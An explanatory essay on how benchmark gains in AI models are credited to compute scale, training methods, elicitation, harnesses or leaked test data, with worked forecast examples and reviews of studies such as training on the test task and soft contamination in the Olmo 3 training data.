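# Why crediting AI capability gains to the wrong source distorts forecasts and safety judgments

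## Where capability gains come from and how crediting the wrong source distorts a forecast

Researchers measure what AI systems can do mainly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems, such as mathematics questions or bugs in real software, with answers that a program can check. A capability gain is a rise in measured performance, either when a new system scores higher than an earlier one or when one system scores higher on a second test than on a first. Attribution means claiming how much of the gain came from each source, measured against a stated alternative, such as the old model under the new test conditions.

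Forecasters project past capability gains into the future, so they need to know what caused those gains and which causes will continue. Safety evaluators also need to know what caused a model's results. A developer may justify lighter safeguards by claiming that a model lacks some dangerous ability, but that claim is false if the testers merely failed to bring the ability out.

### Scale, methods, elicitation and leakage

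Scale is the amount of computation ("compute") used in training, along with the accompanying model size and amount of data. Methods and data cover changes that improve performance without more compute, such as a better network design, a better training procedure, or cleaner text. Over time, these changes reduce the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and researchers call this reduction algorithmic progress. They often express the value of a single technique as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match the technique's benefit.

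Elicitation means drawing out ability that a trained model already has, with better prompts, tools, repeated attempts or a little extra training. Much of it happens in the harness (also called a scaffold), the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and multiple turns to work in. A capability overhang is ability in existing models that present use or testing has not drawn out.

Leakage, or contamination, occurs when test problems, answers or close equivalents get into the training data, raising the score without improving the ability the test is meant to measure. Developers may also legitimately train a model on material that resembles a test's format or task but doesn't contain its items. Gains from that training count as gains from methods and data rather than leakage.

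Published estimates divide progress among these sources differently. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) counted only improvements to pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from bulk text. They excluded prompting techniques, better fine-tuning and search as "post-training enhancements", and they could not separate better data from better use of data. Quoting their figure for algorithms as a figure for all progress other than scale is therefore an attribution error.

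Contamination and harness effects on benchmark scores vary widely in size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found a contamination rate of 13.8% in a sample of 513 questions and estimated that contamination raised scores by 3 to 5 percentage points, depending on the category. Harness effects range from about zero to almost 50 points. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-Agent, a harness for software work, and 34% in a generalist harness. For OpenAI's o4-mini, the gap was nearly 48 points.

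Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, found far less. They ran seven models in three production harnesses, then repeated the same combinations to see how much scores vary by chance. On the larger of their two sets of coding tasks, eight of twelve differences between two harnesses running the same model were within 5 points. METR, which tests frontier models, found something similar. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model can complete it at a stated success rate. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that these commercial harnesses did not seem to beat METR's own default harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

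These results are compatible if a badly suited harness can lower a model's score far below its ability, while competent harnesses are nearly interchangeable for most models. Liu and Han cite a case consistent with this, in which one harness scored only 19.1% when a bare-bones adapter connected it to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete adapter. If so, the worst errors should come from old scores measured under crude conditions.

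### Why fine-tuning sits on the border

Fine-tuning trains a model further on examples of a particular task, which changes its internal parameters. But the examples may only show the model which of its existing abilities to use, and in that case fine-tuning does what a good prompt could have done.

The score beforehand does not settle which of the two happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a latent ability and an absent one can start from the same performance. Their proposal is to measure how much information the model absorbs along the way. One feeds it the training examples in sequence and records, before each update, how many bits it would take to encode the correct answer given the model's current predictions. A confident correct prediction costs almost nothing and a surprise costs a lot. From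 each of these costs one subtracts the finished model's average cost on fresh examples, and adds up the differences:

EDL = Σ (ℓᵢ − L_test)

Here EDL stands for excess description length, ℓᵢ is the model's loss on example i before training on it, and L_test is the finished model's average loss.

In a hypothetical case, two models both start at 2 bits per example and finish at 0.1. One drops to 0.1 after five examples, so its EDL is 5 × 1.9, or 9.5 bits. The other drops only after two thousand examples, so its EDL is 3,800 bits. A before-and-after comparison shows the same improvement in both, although only the first looks like elicitation.

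*Bits That Count* applies the measure across several model families and task types. It finds that elicitation needs orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and that a single example is sometimes enough to elicit a large part of what a model can do. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* instead limits how many parameters training can change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the untuned and fully tuned model, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95% of it.

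There is still no sharp line between drawing out an ability a model already has and teaching it a new one. Learning an answer format produces its own early burst of improvement, which Donoway and colleagues distinguish from acquiring the ability itself, and a real fine-tuning run can combine all of these. Attribution depends on whether the same treatment would also have improved the earlier model. To the extent that it would have, the gain should not be credited to the newer model.

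### Why shares are not unique

Clean borders would not be enough, because sources interact. Take an invented case with two models and two harnesses:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---:|---:|
| Old model | 10 | 20 |
| New model | 30 | 70 |

The total gain, from the top left to the bottom right, is 60 points. An analyst who swaps the harness first sees it add 10 points and credits the model with the other 50. An analyst who swaps the model first credits it with 20 points and the harness with 40. Both analysts' arithmetic is correct. The model alone adds 20 points, the harness alone adds 10, and the other 30 appear only when the two are combined. Each analyst credits those 30 points to whichever part was swapped second.

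The usual remedy is to average over the orders, which gives the harness 25 points and the model 35. This average is the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint product among contributors. Here it splits the joint 30 points equally. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) used it in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* to divide progress in image recognition among algorithms, compute and data, averaging over six orders of substitution. The resulting shares add up to the whole and do not depend on the order, but they do depend on which two networks are compared. Algorithms get 70.6% of the credit between AlexNet, a landmark network of 2012, and the later ResNeXt-101, but 43.7% between AlexNet and ViT-H/14.

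Those vision systems are now outdated, as are the language models from 2012 to 2023 that Ho and colleagues studied with the same method. They credited 60 to 95% of the gains to compute scaling and 5 to 40% to algorithms. The ranges are wide partly because new algorithms and larger scale tended to arrive together. This leaves the top-right and bottom-left cells of the table above nearly empty, so their values have to be estimated with a fitted formula. More recently, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of what earlier estimates counted as algorithmic progress may follow from growing compute, which would be a strong form of interaction.

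Other conventions divide the joint part differently. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and harnesses on medical tasks, splits the variation in scores into model, harness, interaction and reruns, then defines the "harness share" as the harness effect plus the whole interaction. By that definition, the harness accounts for 41% of the variation in the invented table, compared with 30% if the interaction is left out.

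In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a coding benchmark, the choice among three models explains 2.7% of the variance in whether a run solves a task, and the choice of harness explains 0.3%. Both shares are small partly because differences between tasks account for 32% of the variance. These shares do not measure how many points of a new model's gain came from its harness.

Interactions between model and harness can even reverse the sign of the harness's effect, as in Liu and Han's pass rates. Qwen3.8-27B scored 79.3% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness with a single command-line tool. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash averaged 83.6% over two runs in OpenCode, a fuller product, for a gain of 4.3 points. Switching to OpenCode first, while keeping Qwen, lowers the pass rate by 9.2 points. This loss coincides with model responses being cut off at a length limit, which OpenCode does not continue. Switching to OpenCode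 after changing the model to DeepSeek raises the pass rate by 1.8 points. The harness's Shapley value is the average of these two effects, minus 3.7 points, which does not match its effect on either model.

The averages in the invented table, 35 and 25 points, are the wrong numbers for most decisions. Someone who plans to run the next model in the new harness needs to know how much a better model adds there, which is 50 points. Someone who wants to know how much of the old model's ability was unused needs to know how much the new harness adds to that model's score, which is 10 points.

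### A worked forecast

Forecasters rarely have scores for both the old and new models in both the old and new harnesses. HAL, a public leaderboard of AI agents, lists scores for several models run in Anthropic's Claude Code harness on a test of reproducing published research. Its *Claude Code* page gives Claude Opus 4.1 about 42% and the later Opus 4.5 about 78%, a like-for-like comparison. HAL's evaluators first ran Opus 4.5 in their own harness, CORE-Agent. According to a note on the *CORE-Bench Hard* page, the model did drastically better in Claude Code, especially after the evaluators corrected some grading errors. Comparing an older model's CORE-Agent score with Opus 4.5's Claude Code score would have credited the new model with gains that came from the harness.

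An invented example shows how such a mix-up distorts a forecast. A benchmark score rises from 40 to 70 between two models while training compute grows a hundredfold. A forecaster who credits all 30 points to scale calculates a gain of 15 points per tenfold increase in compute and predicts a score of 85 after the next one. Now suppose that 12 of the 30 points came from another source.

| Source of the 12 points | Old model's true level | New model's true level | Points per tenfold of compute | Score after the next tenfold |
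|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Scale, like the other 18 | 40 | 70 | 15 | 85 |
| Leaked answers in the new model's training data | 40 | 58 | 9 | 67, on fresh problems |
| A harness that also works on the old model | 52 | 70 | 9 | 79 |

Both mistakes make the slope too steep by 6 points per tenfold increase, but they distort the scores in opposite directions. Leakage overstates the present model's score, which should be 58. Missed elicitation understates the earlier model's score, which should be 52, and leaves the present model's score correct at 70.

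So the forecast of 85 is 18 points too high in the leakage case (12 from the wrong starting level and 6 from the wrong slope) and 6 points too high in the harness case. Each further tenfold increase in compute adds another 6 points to either error. Which error does more harm depends on the decision the forecast is used for.

A simple formula shows when these results hold. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a score as true quality plus systematic bias plus noise. Subtracting one model's score from another's cancels any bias the two share, so leakage distorts a trend only if it differs between models. If leaked answers had given both models 12 extra points, their true levels would be 28 and 58, and the slope would still be 15. If the older model had gained more from leakage, the measured slope would be too shallow.

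There is some evidence, from one test of tax-law reasoning, that contamination is higher in newer models, which can make a capability trend look steeper than it is. *Reasoners or Translators?* (2026) measured about 90% contamination for Gemini 3 Pro, which answered 94.85% of one set of questions correctly, and about 30% for the older GPT-4.1, which answered 85.66%. Newer models are also more capable, so contamination may not explain the higher score. However, contamination correlated only weakly with accuracy when the models worked through Prolog, a logic programming language, which makes it more plausible that contamination raised their scores when they answered directly.

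The harness row holds only if the new harness helps both models equally. Suppose instead that the old model scores 40 in both harnesses, while the new model scores 58 in the old harness and 70 in the new one. The slope is then 9 in the old harness and 15 in the new one, and each is correct for its own conditions. Telling this case from the one in the table requires running the old model again in the new harness. Testers often don't do this, although Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025), in *The Elicitation Game*, note that people have drawn hidden abilities out of models long after their release. An old score is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model can do, leakage aside.

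Noise alone can distort a forecast. Liu and Han cite work in which scores from ten runs of the same setup on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, varied by up to 6 points. If the difference between the two invented scores were off by that much, the slope would change by 3 points per tenfold increase.

Real forecasts also use a curve instead of a straight line, since at 15 points per tenfold increase the invented score would reach 100 after two more increases. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits an S-shaped curve to the best scores at each level of training compute, including scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, and finds that it does about as well as a more flexible curve. A better curve doesn't correct inflated scores in the data it is fitted to. The same study separately tests for score inflation after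 a benchmark's release.

### Benchmark points are not equal steps of ability

All of these calculations assume, without any guarantee, that 12 points at the bottom of the range are worth the same as 12 points at the top. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, argues that no measure of AI capability has an interval scale, one on which each unit stands for the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius stands for the same change in temperature. Scores can usually rank two models, but they cannot show that one gap in ability is twice another. In indexes that combine many benchmarks, the spacing between scores comes from an assumed curve.

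Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, reports that standard statistical methods for extracting a general ability from many scores tend to return a proxy for model size, so crediting a gain to "general ability" may just mean crediting it to scale.

Redoing the invented forecast in log-odds shows how much this matters. Log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, and they stretch the scale near 0 and 100. The three predictions of 85, 67 and 79 become about 81, 67 and 77, so their order doesn't change. The two corrected slopes, which were identical in points, now differ, and the same 12 points make up 42% of the gain when they come from leaked answers and 39% when they come from the harness. That difference is small in the middle of the range, but near 0 or 100, where scores on many benchmarks start and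 finish, the choice of scale can determine which source gets the larger share.

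## Newer models that seemed to get more from their compute: MMLU and GSM8K

From 2022 to mid-2024, newer open-weight language models (whose parameters anyone can download) seemed to perform better for the same amount of training compute. A forecaster could reasonably have attributed this to better methods and data, and estimates of algorithmic progress count gains of this kind. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) found an explanation that gives the newer models less credit.

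They tested 56 base models, which have been pre-trained but not tuned as assistants. The models had between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and the newest date from June 2024, so all of them are far behind today's leading systems. The two main tests were MMLU and GSM8K, which is a set of multi-step mathematics word problems.

The researchers estimated a model's pre-training compute by multiplying its number of parameters by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and by six. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, comes to about 7.2 × 10²³ operations. Llama 2 70B is almost nine times larger but was trained on only 2 trillion tokens, so its estimate is similar, at 8.4 × 10²³.

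At equal compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7.3 points higher on MMLU and 19.1 points higher on GSM8K, on average. These figures come from a regression:

A = α · max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r

- A is a model's accuracy and C is its pre-training compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on a test with four options.
- c_e is the point on the log-compute scale below which models do no better than guessing.
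- α is the accuracy gained per unit of log compute beyond that point.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones.
- θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.

When a newer and an older model have the same training compute C, only the θN term differs between them, so θ is the expected gap in their scores. The regression accounts for over 90% of the variation in scores. But θ includes the effect of everything other than compute that changed around November 2023, so we can't tell from it whether training methods got better.

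### Giving every model the same preparation

The researchers chose November 2023 because around then technical reports began to mention a new kind of pre-training data. The developers of Qwen and Olmo 1.7 mixed instruction data (tasks with model answers) into pre-training. StableLM 2's developers rewrote some of their data to look more like question answering, and the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixtures through extensive benchmark trials.

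Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues call all of this "training on the test task" and regard it as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more deliberate version, which scores pre-training documents by their similarity to benchmark questions and answers.

Outsiders can't measure how much task data a given model has been trained on, because most developers keep their pre-training data secret. The researchers therefore trained every model further on the same task data before testing it. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Each model went through the data three times.

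The newer models' lead disappeared after fine-tuning. They were half a point behind on MMLU, and the difference on GSM8K was also about half a point. Neither difference was statistically significant. The older models had gained far more from the fine-tuning, and many that had scored no better than chance improved by more than ten points.

The fine-tuning settings might have suited the older models better. To check, the researchers picked the best learning rate for each newer model and left the older ones on the original settings. The MMLU difference only moved from −0.5 to +0.5 points. Moving the cutoff date to September 2023 or January 2024 didn't change the conclusion either.

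### Recreating the gap

If training on the test task explains the newer models' lead, then training copies of older models on it should produce the same lead over the originals. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the copies for one pass through the task data. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models did. We would expect this difference if some of the newer models had not trained on the test task. When the researchers then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, the gaps shrank to 0.6 points.

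A second check used two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (commonsense reasoning). Testers usually score these by the cloze method, which counts as the model's answer the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. MMLU questions instead list all the options, and the model picks one. The researchers rewrote ARC and HellaSwag in MMLU's style, and also scored MMLU by the cloze method. The table gives the gap between newer and older models at equal compute, in percentage points.

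| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column are statistically significant. Both formats use the same questions and correct answers, so a model that had memorised them should also do better under cloze scoring. The newer models led only when they had to choose from a list, which suggests they had become better at multiple-choice tests in general.

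*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) gives separate evidence that knowing a fact and picking it from a list are different skills. During pre-training, competence at completing factual sentences appeared at 70,000 steps, and competence at multiple-choice questions at 99,000.

The second check doesn't rule out leakage completely, because a model could memorise a leaked question together with its answer letter, which would help only in the multiple-choice format. But the newer models also led by about 1.5 points on both GPQA and MuSR, which leaderboard maintainers considered uncontaminated. GPQA's owners restrict access to its questions, and MuSR was then very new. Fine-tuning the older and newer models equally cut both leads to 0.2 points or less.

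The evidence against leakage is weaker for GSM8K. The format check doesn't cover it, and the same maintainers reported that some instruction-tuning sets had included GSM8K. Reworded copies of test problems would be even harder to detect.

### What happened to emergent abilities

Researchers call an ability emergent when models perform near chance up to some scale and then improve sharply. Such abilities are hard to forecast because results from small models don't predict the jump. On MMLU, the older models began to rise above chance at about 1.3 × 10²² operations, roughly the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After fine-tuning on 64,000 task examples, the same models began to do so at 5.6 × 10²⁰, roughly the scale of Pythia 410M.

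The threshold had fallen by a factor of about 23. A straight line in log compute also explained 95% of the variation in accuracy, up from 63%. On GSM8K, the same number of examples lowered the threshold by a factor of only about five.

Schaeffer and colleagues had earlier argued that emergence comes from all-or-nothing measures such as accuracy, and that a graded measure would show steady improvement. But the jump on MMLU remained when Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues switched to the Brier score, a graded measure based on the probability a model puts on each answer. Cloze scoring produced a smoother curve, even with accuracy as the measure. The small models evidently knew some of the answers but could not handle the multiple-choice format, and earlier work had found them especially prone to choosing option A.

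### Less progress, but better old models

After every model received the same fine-tuning, the gap at equal compute between the best scores from before and after November 2023 shrank about sixfold. Untuned Pythia models did no better than guessing, but after fine-tuning they followed much the same curve as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5. The original scores therefore understated what the older models could do and made the trend too steep, as in the invented harness example.

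For MMLU, the fine-tuning probably drew out existing ability, so the older models had a capability overhang. Practice on other multiple-choice tests can't teach much of the knowledge that MMLU covers, and under cloze scoring the older models nearly match the newer ones without any fine-tuning. It is much less clear whether the fine-tuning also drew out existing ability for GSM8K, since 600,000 mathematics examples could teach a model a good deal of mathematics.

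*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) reports similar effects with much less outside information. Its method trains a model on one labelled example and then on the unlabelled test questions, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. On a clinical diagnosis test, this raised Gemma-3-1B's score from 21.9% to 42.3% and MedGemma-3-4B's from 69.4% to 86%.

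One example can't teach a model much medicine, so most of this gain probably came from knowledge the model already had. At least one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, still needed the example. Without it, the majority-vote training collapsed, and the model answered "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time.

Wang and Heckel also report that fine-tuned mathematics models led the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B by an average of 27 points, and that their method nearly removed this lead. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, kept an advantage. This evidence is harder to interpret because researchers dispute whether Qwen2.5 models had already seen the test answers.

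Which score to use depends on the decision. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) extended equal fine-tuning to 24 benchmarks and 61 models in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They write that direct testing is useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy, while testing after fine-tuning shows what it could achieve once adapted. The newer models' lead was real for anyone who wanted to use them without further fine-tuning.

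Newer models also improved in a way that a comparison at equal training compute misses. Llama 3 8B performed about as well as Llama 2 70B, and because it is about a ninth of the size, it is much cheaper to run.

### How far the causal argument holds

In an appendix, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues split the newer models' lead into two effects. The indirect effect comes from training on the test task, and the direct effect comes from everything else, after allowing for compute. They treat giving every model the same fine-tuning as an experiment that equalizes the models' training on the task.

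| | Indirect effect (standard error) | Direct effect (standard error) |
|---|---:|---:|
| MMLU | 7.1 points (1.8) | −0.4 points (0.9) |
| GSM8K | 16.8 points (3.2) | 0.0 points (3.2) |

A rough 95% interval for the direct effect on MMLU is −2.2 to 1.4 points, so other improvements could have added only a little. On GSM8K the interval is about −6 to 6 points, so other improvements in training could account for up to a third of the original 19-point lead without being statistically significant.

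The split also depends on assumptions, one of which is that the models get enough task data for any earlier head start to stop mattering (saturation). The paper's evidence for saturation is that the older models caught up, but that is also the result to be explained, so the argument is partly circular.

The older models didn't fully catch up on two harder tests. The newer models' lead fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 points on MATH Level 5, the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Both remaining leads were significant.

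The researchers suspect that the fine-tuning data was a poor match for these tests. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, while most of the fine-tuning questions had four. When the researchers cut MMLU-Pro down to four options, equal fine-tuning reduced the newer models' lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant. That supports their explanation for MMLU-Pro. They ran no similar test for MATH, so the remaining lead there could reflect better training.

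The choice of training data can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, and its accuracy on a 500-problem MATH test varied by over 16 points depending on the source.

The analysis also assumes that fine-tuning a finished model has the same effect as putting similar data into pre-training. To test this, the researchers trained a classifier to tell older models from newer ones by their compute and benchmark accuracy. It was right 65% of the time on MMLU and 74% on GSM8K. After the older models were fine-tuned, it was right 52 to 53% of the time, close to chance. This fits the assumption, but the test is weak because it used only 56 models and the classifier's accuracy was modest to begin with.

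The mathematics result has a further problem that more data wouldn't solve. If the newer models had learned more mathematics because their pre-training data contained more of it, their advantage would be real, but fine-tuning the older models on 600,000 mathematics examples could still close the gap by teaching them the same thing. The MMLU result is good evidence that newer models had mostly learned to handle a format. The GSM8K result shows that task-related data can account for the lead, but not that the lead was superficial.

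### Later models, and the exception of mathematics

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, from February 2026, covers thousands of post-trained models, most of them later ones. Post-training includes instruction tuning and other work done on a base model. For each level of pre-training compute, the paper estimates the score that 98% of these models fall below.

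Using the best score instead would give too much weight to outliers. One version of Llama 3.2 1B, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, while the next best version scored 36%. The study does not establish the reason for this gap.

The researchers fitted this upper limit to models from one period and checked it against models from the next, mid-2024 to March 2025. If nothing had changed, 98% of the later models would still fall below it. On four of six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the share stayed within two percentage points of 98%. Too many later models exceeded the limit on MATH Level 5 and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The researchers then evaluated about 2,400 more models released up to March 2026, and again the main exceptions were in mathematics.

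The study also estimates the score that a 13-billion-parameter model could reach. From the start of the data to the end, that score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. These estimates hold model size fixed, not compute, so some of both increases may come from training small models on more data.

The stable results are consistent with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' claim that compute explains most of models' scores on knowledge questions once developers have prepared the models well for the tests. The study doesn't retest the November 2023 comparison, because its first period groups all models up to June 2024. It also didn't give the models equal preparation, so it can't show how much of any score came from training on the test task.

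The rise in mathematics could come from better methods, training on the test task or leakage. To look for leakage, the researchers used AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose problems came out in February 2025. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, an older test, and asked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted:

logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ · (released after AIME 2025) + error

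The logit is the log-odds transformation described earlier. A positive γ would be consistent with leaked answers. Among 90 models, γ was positive but not statistically significant (p = 0.15), and the researchers conclude that modest contamination remains possible.

The test could also miss leakage that affects both benchmarks. Every model in it came out after MATH-500. If the newest ones had been trained on more of the MATH-500 answers, their predicted AIME scores would be too high, which could hide an inflated AIME result. A significant γ would have been ambiguous too, since newer models might just have become better at competition problems.

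## Leaked test problems: the Olmo 3 training data and forecasts of SWE-bench Verified

Unlike most developers, the Allen Institute for AI published the training data for its Olmo 3 models. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched that data for problems from four benchmarks, then measured how much such problems in training data can raise a model's score.

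Spiesberger and colleagues looked mainly for semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words, or a broader problem with the same solution. For example, MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, includes a task to flatten a nested list. Olmo 3's pre-training data contains another function that does this, with different variable names and a different method. A model that learns to write that function has learned to solve the MBPP task, even though the two texts share little wording. They call training on semantic duplicates "soft contamination".

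### What the search found

The researchers searched a 1% sample of the pre-training data and all of the post-training data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model converted each passage and test item into a list of numbers representing its content, so the researchers could rank passages by similarity to each item. For MBPP and CodeForces, a set of programming-contest problems, they took 100 close matches per item from each of five datasets. One language model judged whether each match was a duplicate, and a stronger model rechecked the matches that the first had flagged.

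Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. The most similar passage was a duplicate for only 28.4% of the CodeForces problems, so a search that checked only that passage would have found duplicates for far fewer of them.

The search also found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the ZebraLogic test set in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage. ZebraLogic is a benchmark of logic-grid puzzles, and the Olmo team had reported scores on it. The team has since fixed the error. The search found no duplicates for MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems written as long stories, such as murder mysteries.

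Spiesberger and colleagues regard their percentages as lower bounds because they searched little of the pre-training data and their first judge missed some duplicates that human annotators recognised. This is convincing for MBPP, where 40% of the sampled close matches were duplicates, but the CodeForces figure is less secure. Each problem had 500 candidates, so a judge with an independent 0.3% chance of wrongly accepting each one would flag about 78% of problems even if no duplicates existed. The first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in some categories, so the CodeForces figure depends heavily on the second check.

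Developers normally filter test problems out of their training data by looking for shared wording. GPT-3's developers searched for matching runs of 13 words, and GPT-4's for matching strings of 50 characters. Spiesberger and colleagues applied these and other filters to the duplicates they had found. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. A developer can therefore filter its data in good faith, report having done so, and still train on most of the problems equivalent to those in a test.

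### How much duplicates add to a score

To measure the effect on scores, the researchers split each benchmark in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. Memorising answers should raise the model's score only on the trained half, while a general improvement in reasoning or programming should also raise its score on the related benchmark.

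| Benchmark and training data | Score before | Half with duplicates | Other half | Related benchmark, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, regenerated stories | 66.0 | 85.8 | 86.2 | 28.3 → 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9 | 39.2 | 36.2 | 50.1 → 49.3 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
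| MBPP, semantic duplicates | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

The effect varies widely. On MuSR, both kinds of duplicate raised scores by about 20 points on both halves. Paraphrased ZebraLogic puzzles barely raised scores, and one heavier rewriting lowered the score by more than 8 points. The ZebraLogic and MBPP results are harder to interpret because Olmo 3 had already trained on copies or equivalents of many of these problems.

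Spiesberger and colleagues call the overall pattern shallow generalization, meaning that gains extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the benchmark they paired with MuSR, where random guessing would get about 24%, so that benchmark may have been too hard to show a moderate improvement in reasoning. The one paired with ZebraLogic consists of science questions instead of logic puzzles. MBPP had the best-matched partner, HumanEval, which also tests Python programming, and semantic duplicates raised the HumanEval score by nearly 12 points.

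It is also debatable whether the MuSR gain on the other half counts as leakage. The training data contained no duplicates of those items, only stories of the same kind with worked answers written by Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model. A developer who wrote new MuSR-style stories without seeing the test might get a similar gain, and that would be legitimate training on the test task.

The researchers then repeated the MuSR experiment with fewer duplicates. They estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP problem, and applied that rate to MuSR. One version of each model trained on 10,000 ordinary examples, and the other trained on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items. After ten passes through the data, the versions trained on duplicates scored higher on the other half of MuSR, by 11.4 points for Olmo-3-7B and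 Qwen3.5-9B and 9.9 points for Qwen3-8B.

This rate is not very realistic for MuSR. It comes from MBPP, whose simple exercises have many equivalents, while Olmo 3's data contained no duplicates of MuSR. Because the researchers duplicated all 125 items at once, MuSR stories also made up a twentieth of the training set. Part of Olmo's 11.4-point lead came from the comparison model's score falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. Without that drop, the lead would have been about 5 points. The Qwen results don't have this problem, since their comparison models improved during training.

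So leakage that ordinary filters miss can plausibly add around 10 points to a score, at least on some benchmarks. Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that benchmark gains are "confounded (and so partially shallow), not that they are illusory". They also suspect that duplicates become more common as training sets grow, which would make capability trends look too steep. But they searched the data of only one model family, so they haven't measured how leakage changed between model generations.

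### A forecast from release dates

In February 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) predicted how well AI agents would score on SWE-bench Verified about a year later. The work came from Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behaviour, and MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. It is a useful test case because it gives separate predictions for weak and strong elicitation.

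Their method has two steps. The first predicts a model's Elo rating from its release date. Elo ratings come from chess, where they summarise who beats whom. The ones in the forecast came from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The second step predicts the benchmark score from the rating:

z = c · t + d

y = σ(e · z + f)

- t is the release date and z is the predicted Elo rating.
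- y is the predicted share of problems solved.
- σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1.
- c, d, e and f are constants fitted to earlier models.

The researchers fitted the straight line only to models that were the best available when they came out. They fitted the S-curve to all the models, assuming that rating and score are related in the same way in leading models as in others.

Before making the forecast, they tested six methods on 38 older models, fitting each method to earlier releases and predicting the scores of later ones. The typical error (root mean square) was 9.5 percentage points with Elo as an intermediate step and 12.5 when predicting scores directly from dates. A general-ability measure extracted from several benchmarks had a slightly lower error, 8.2 points, but Elo ratings were available for more of the leading models. Some of these tests covered predictions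 only two months ahead, so they are weak evidence of accuracy over a year.

Pimpale and colleagues use release date in their forecast because it stands in for both growing compute and better methods. It also stands in for anything else that changed over time, including leakage. The forecast is easy to produce because it doesn't require attributing gains to particular causes, but it wouldn't show if one of those causes stopped or a new one appeared.

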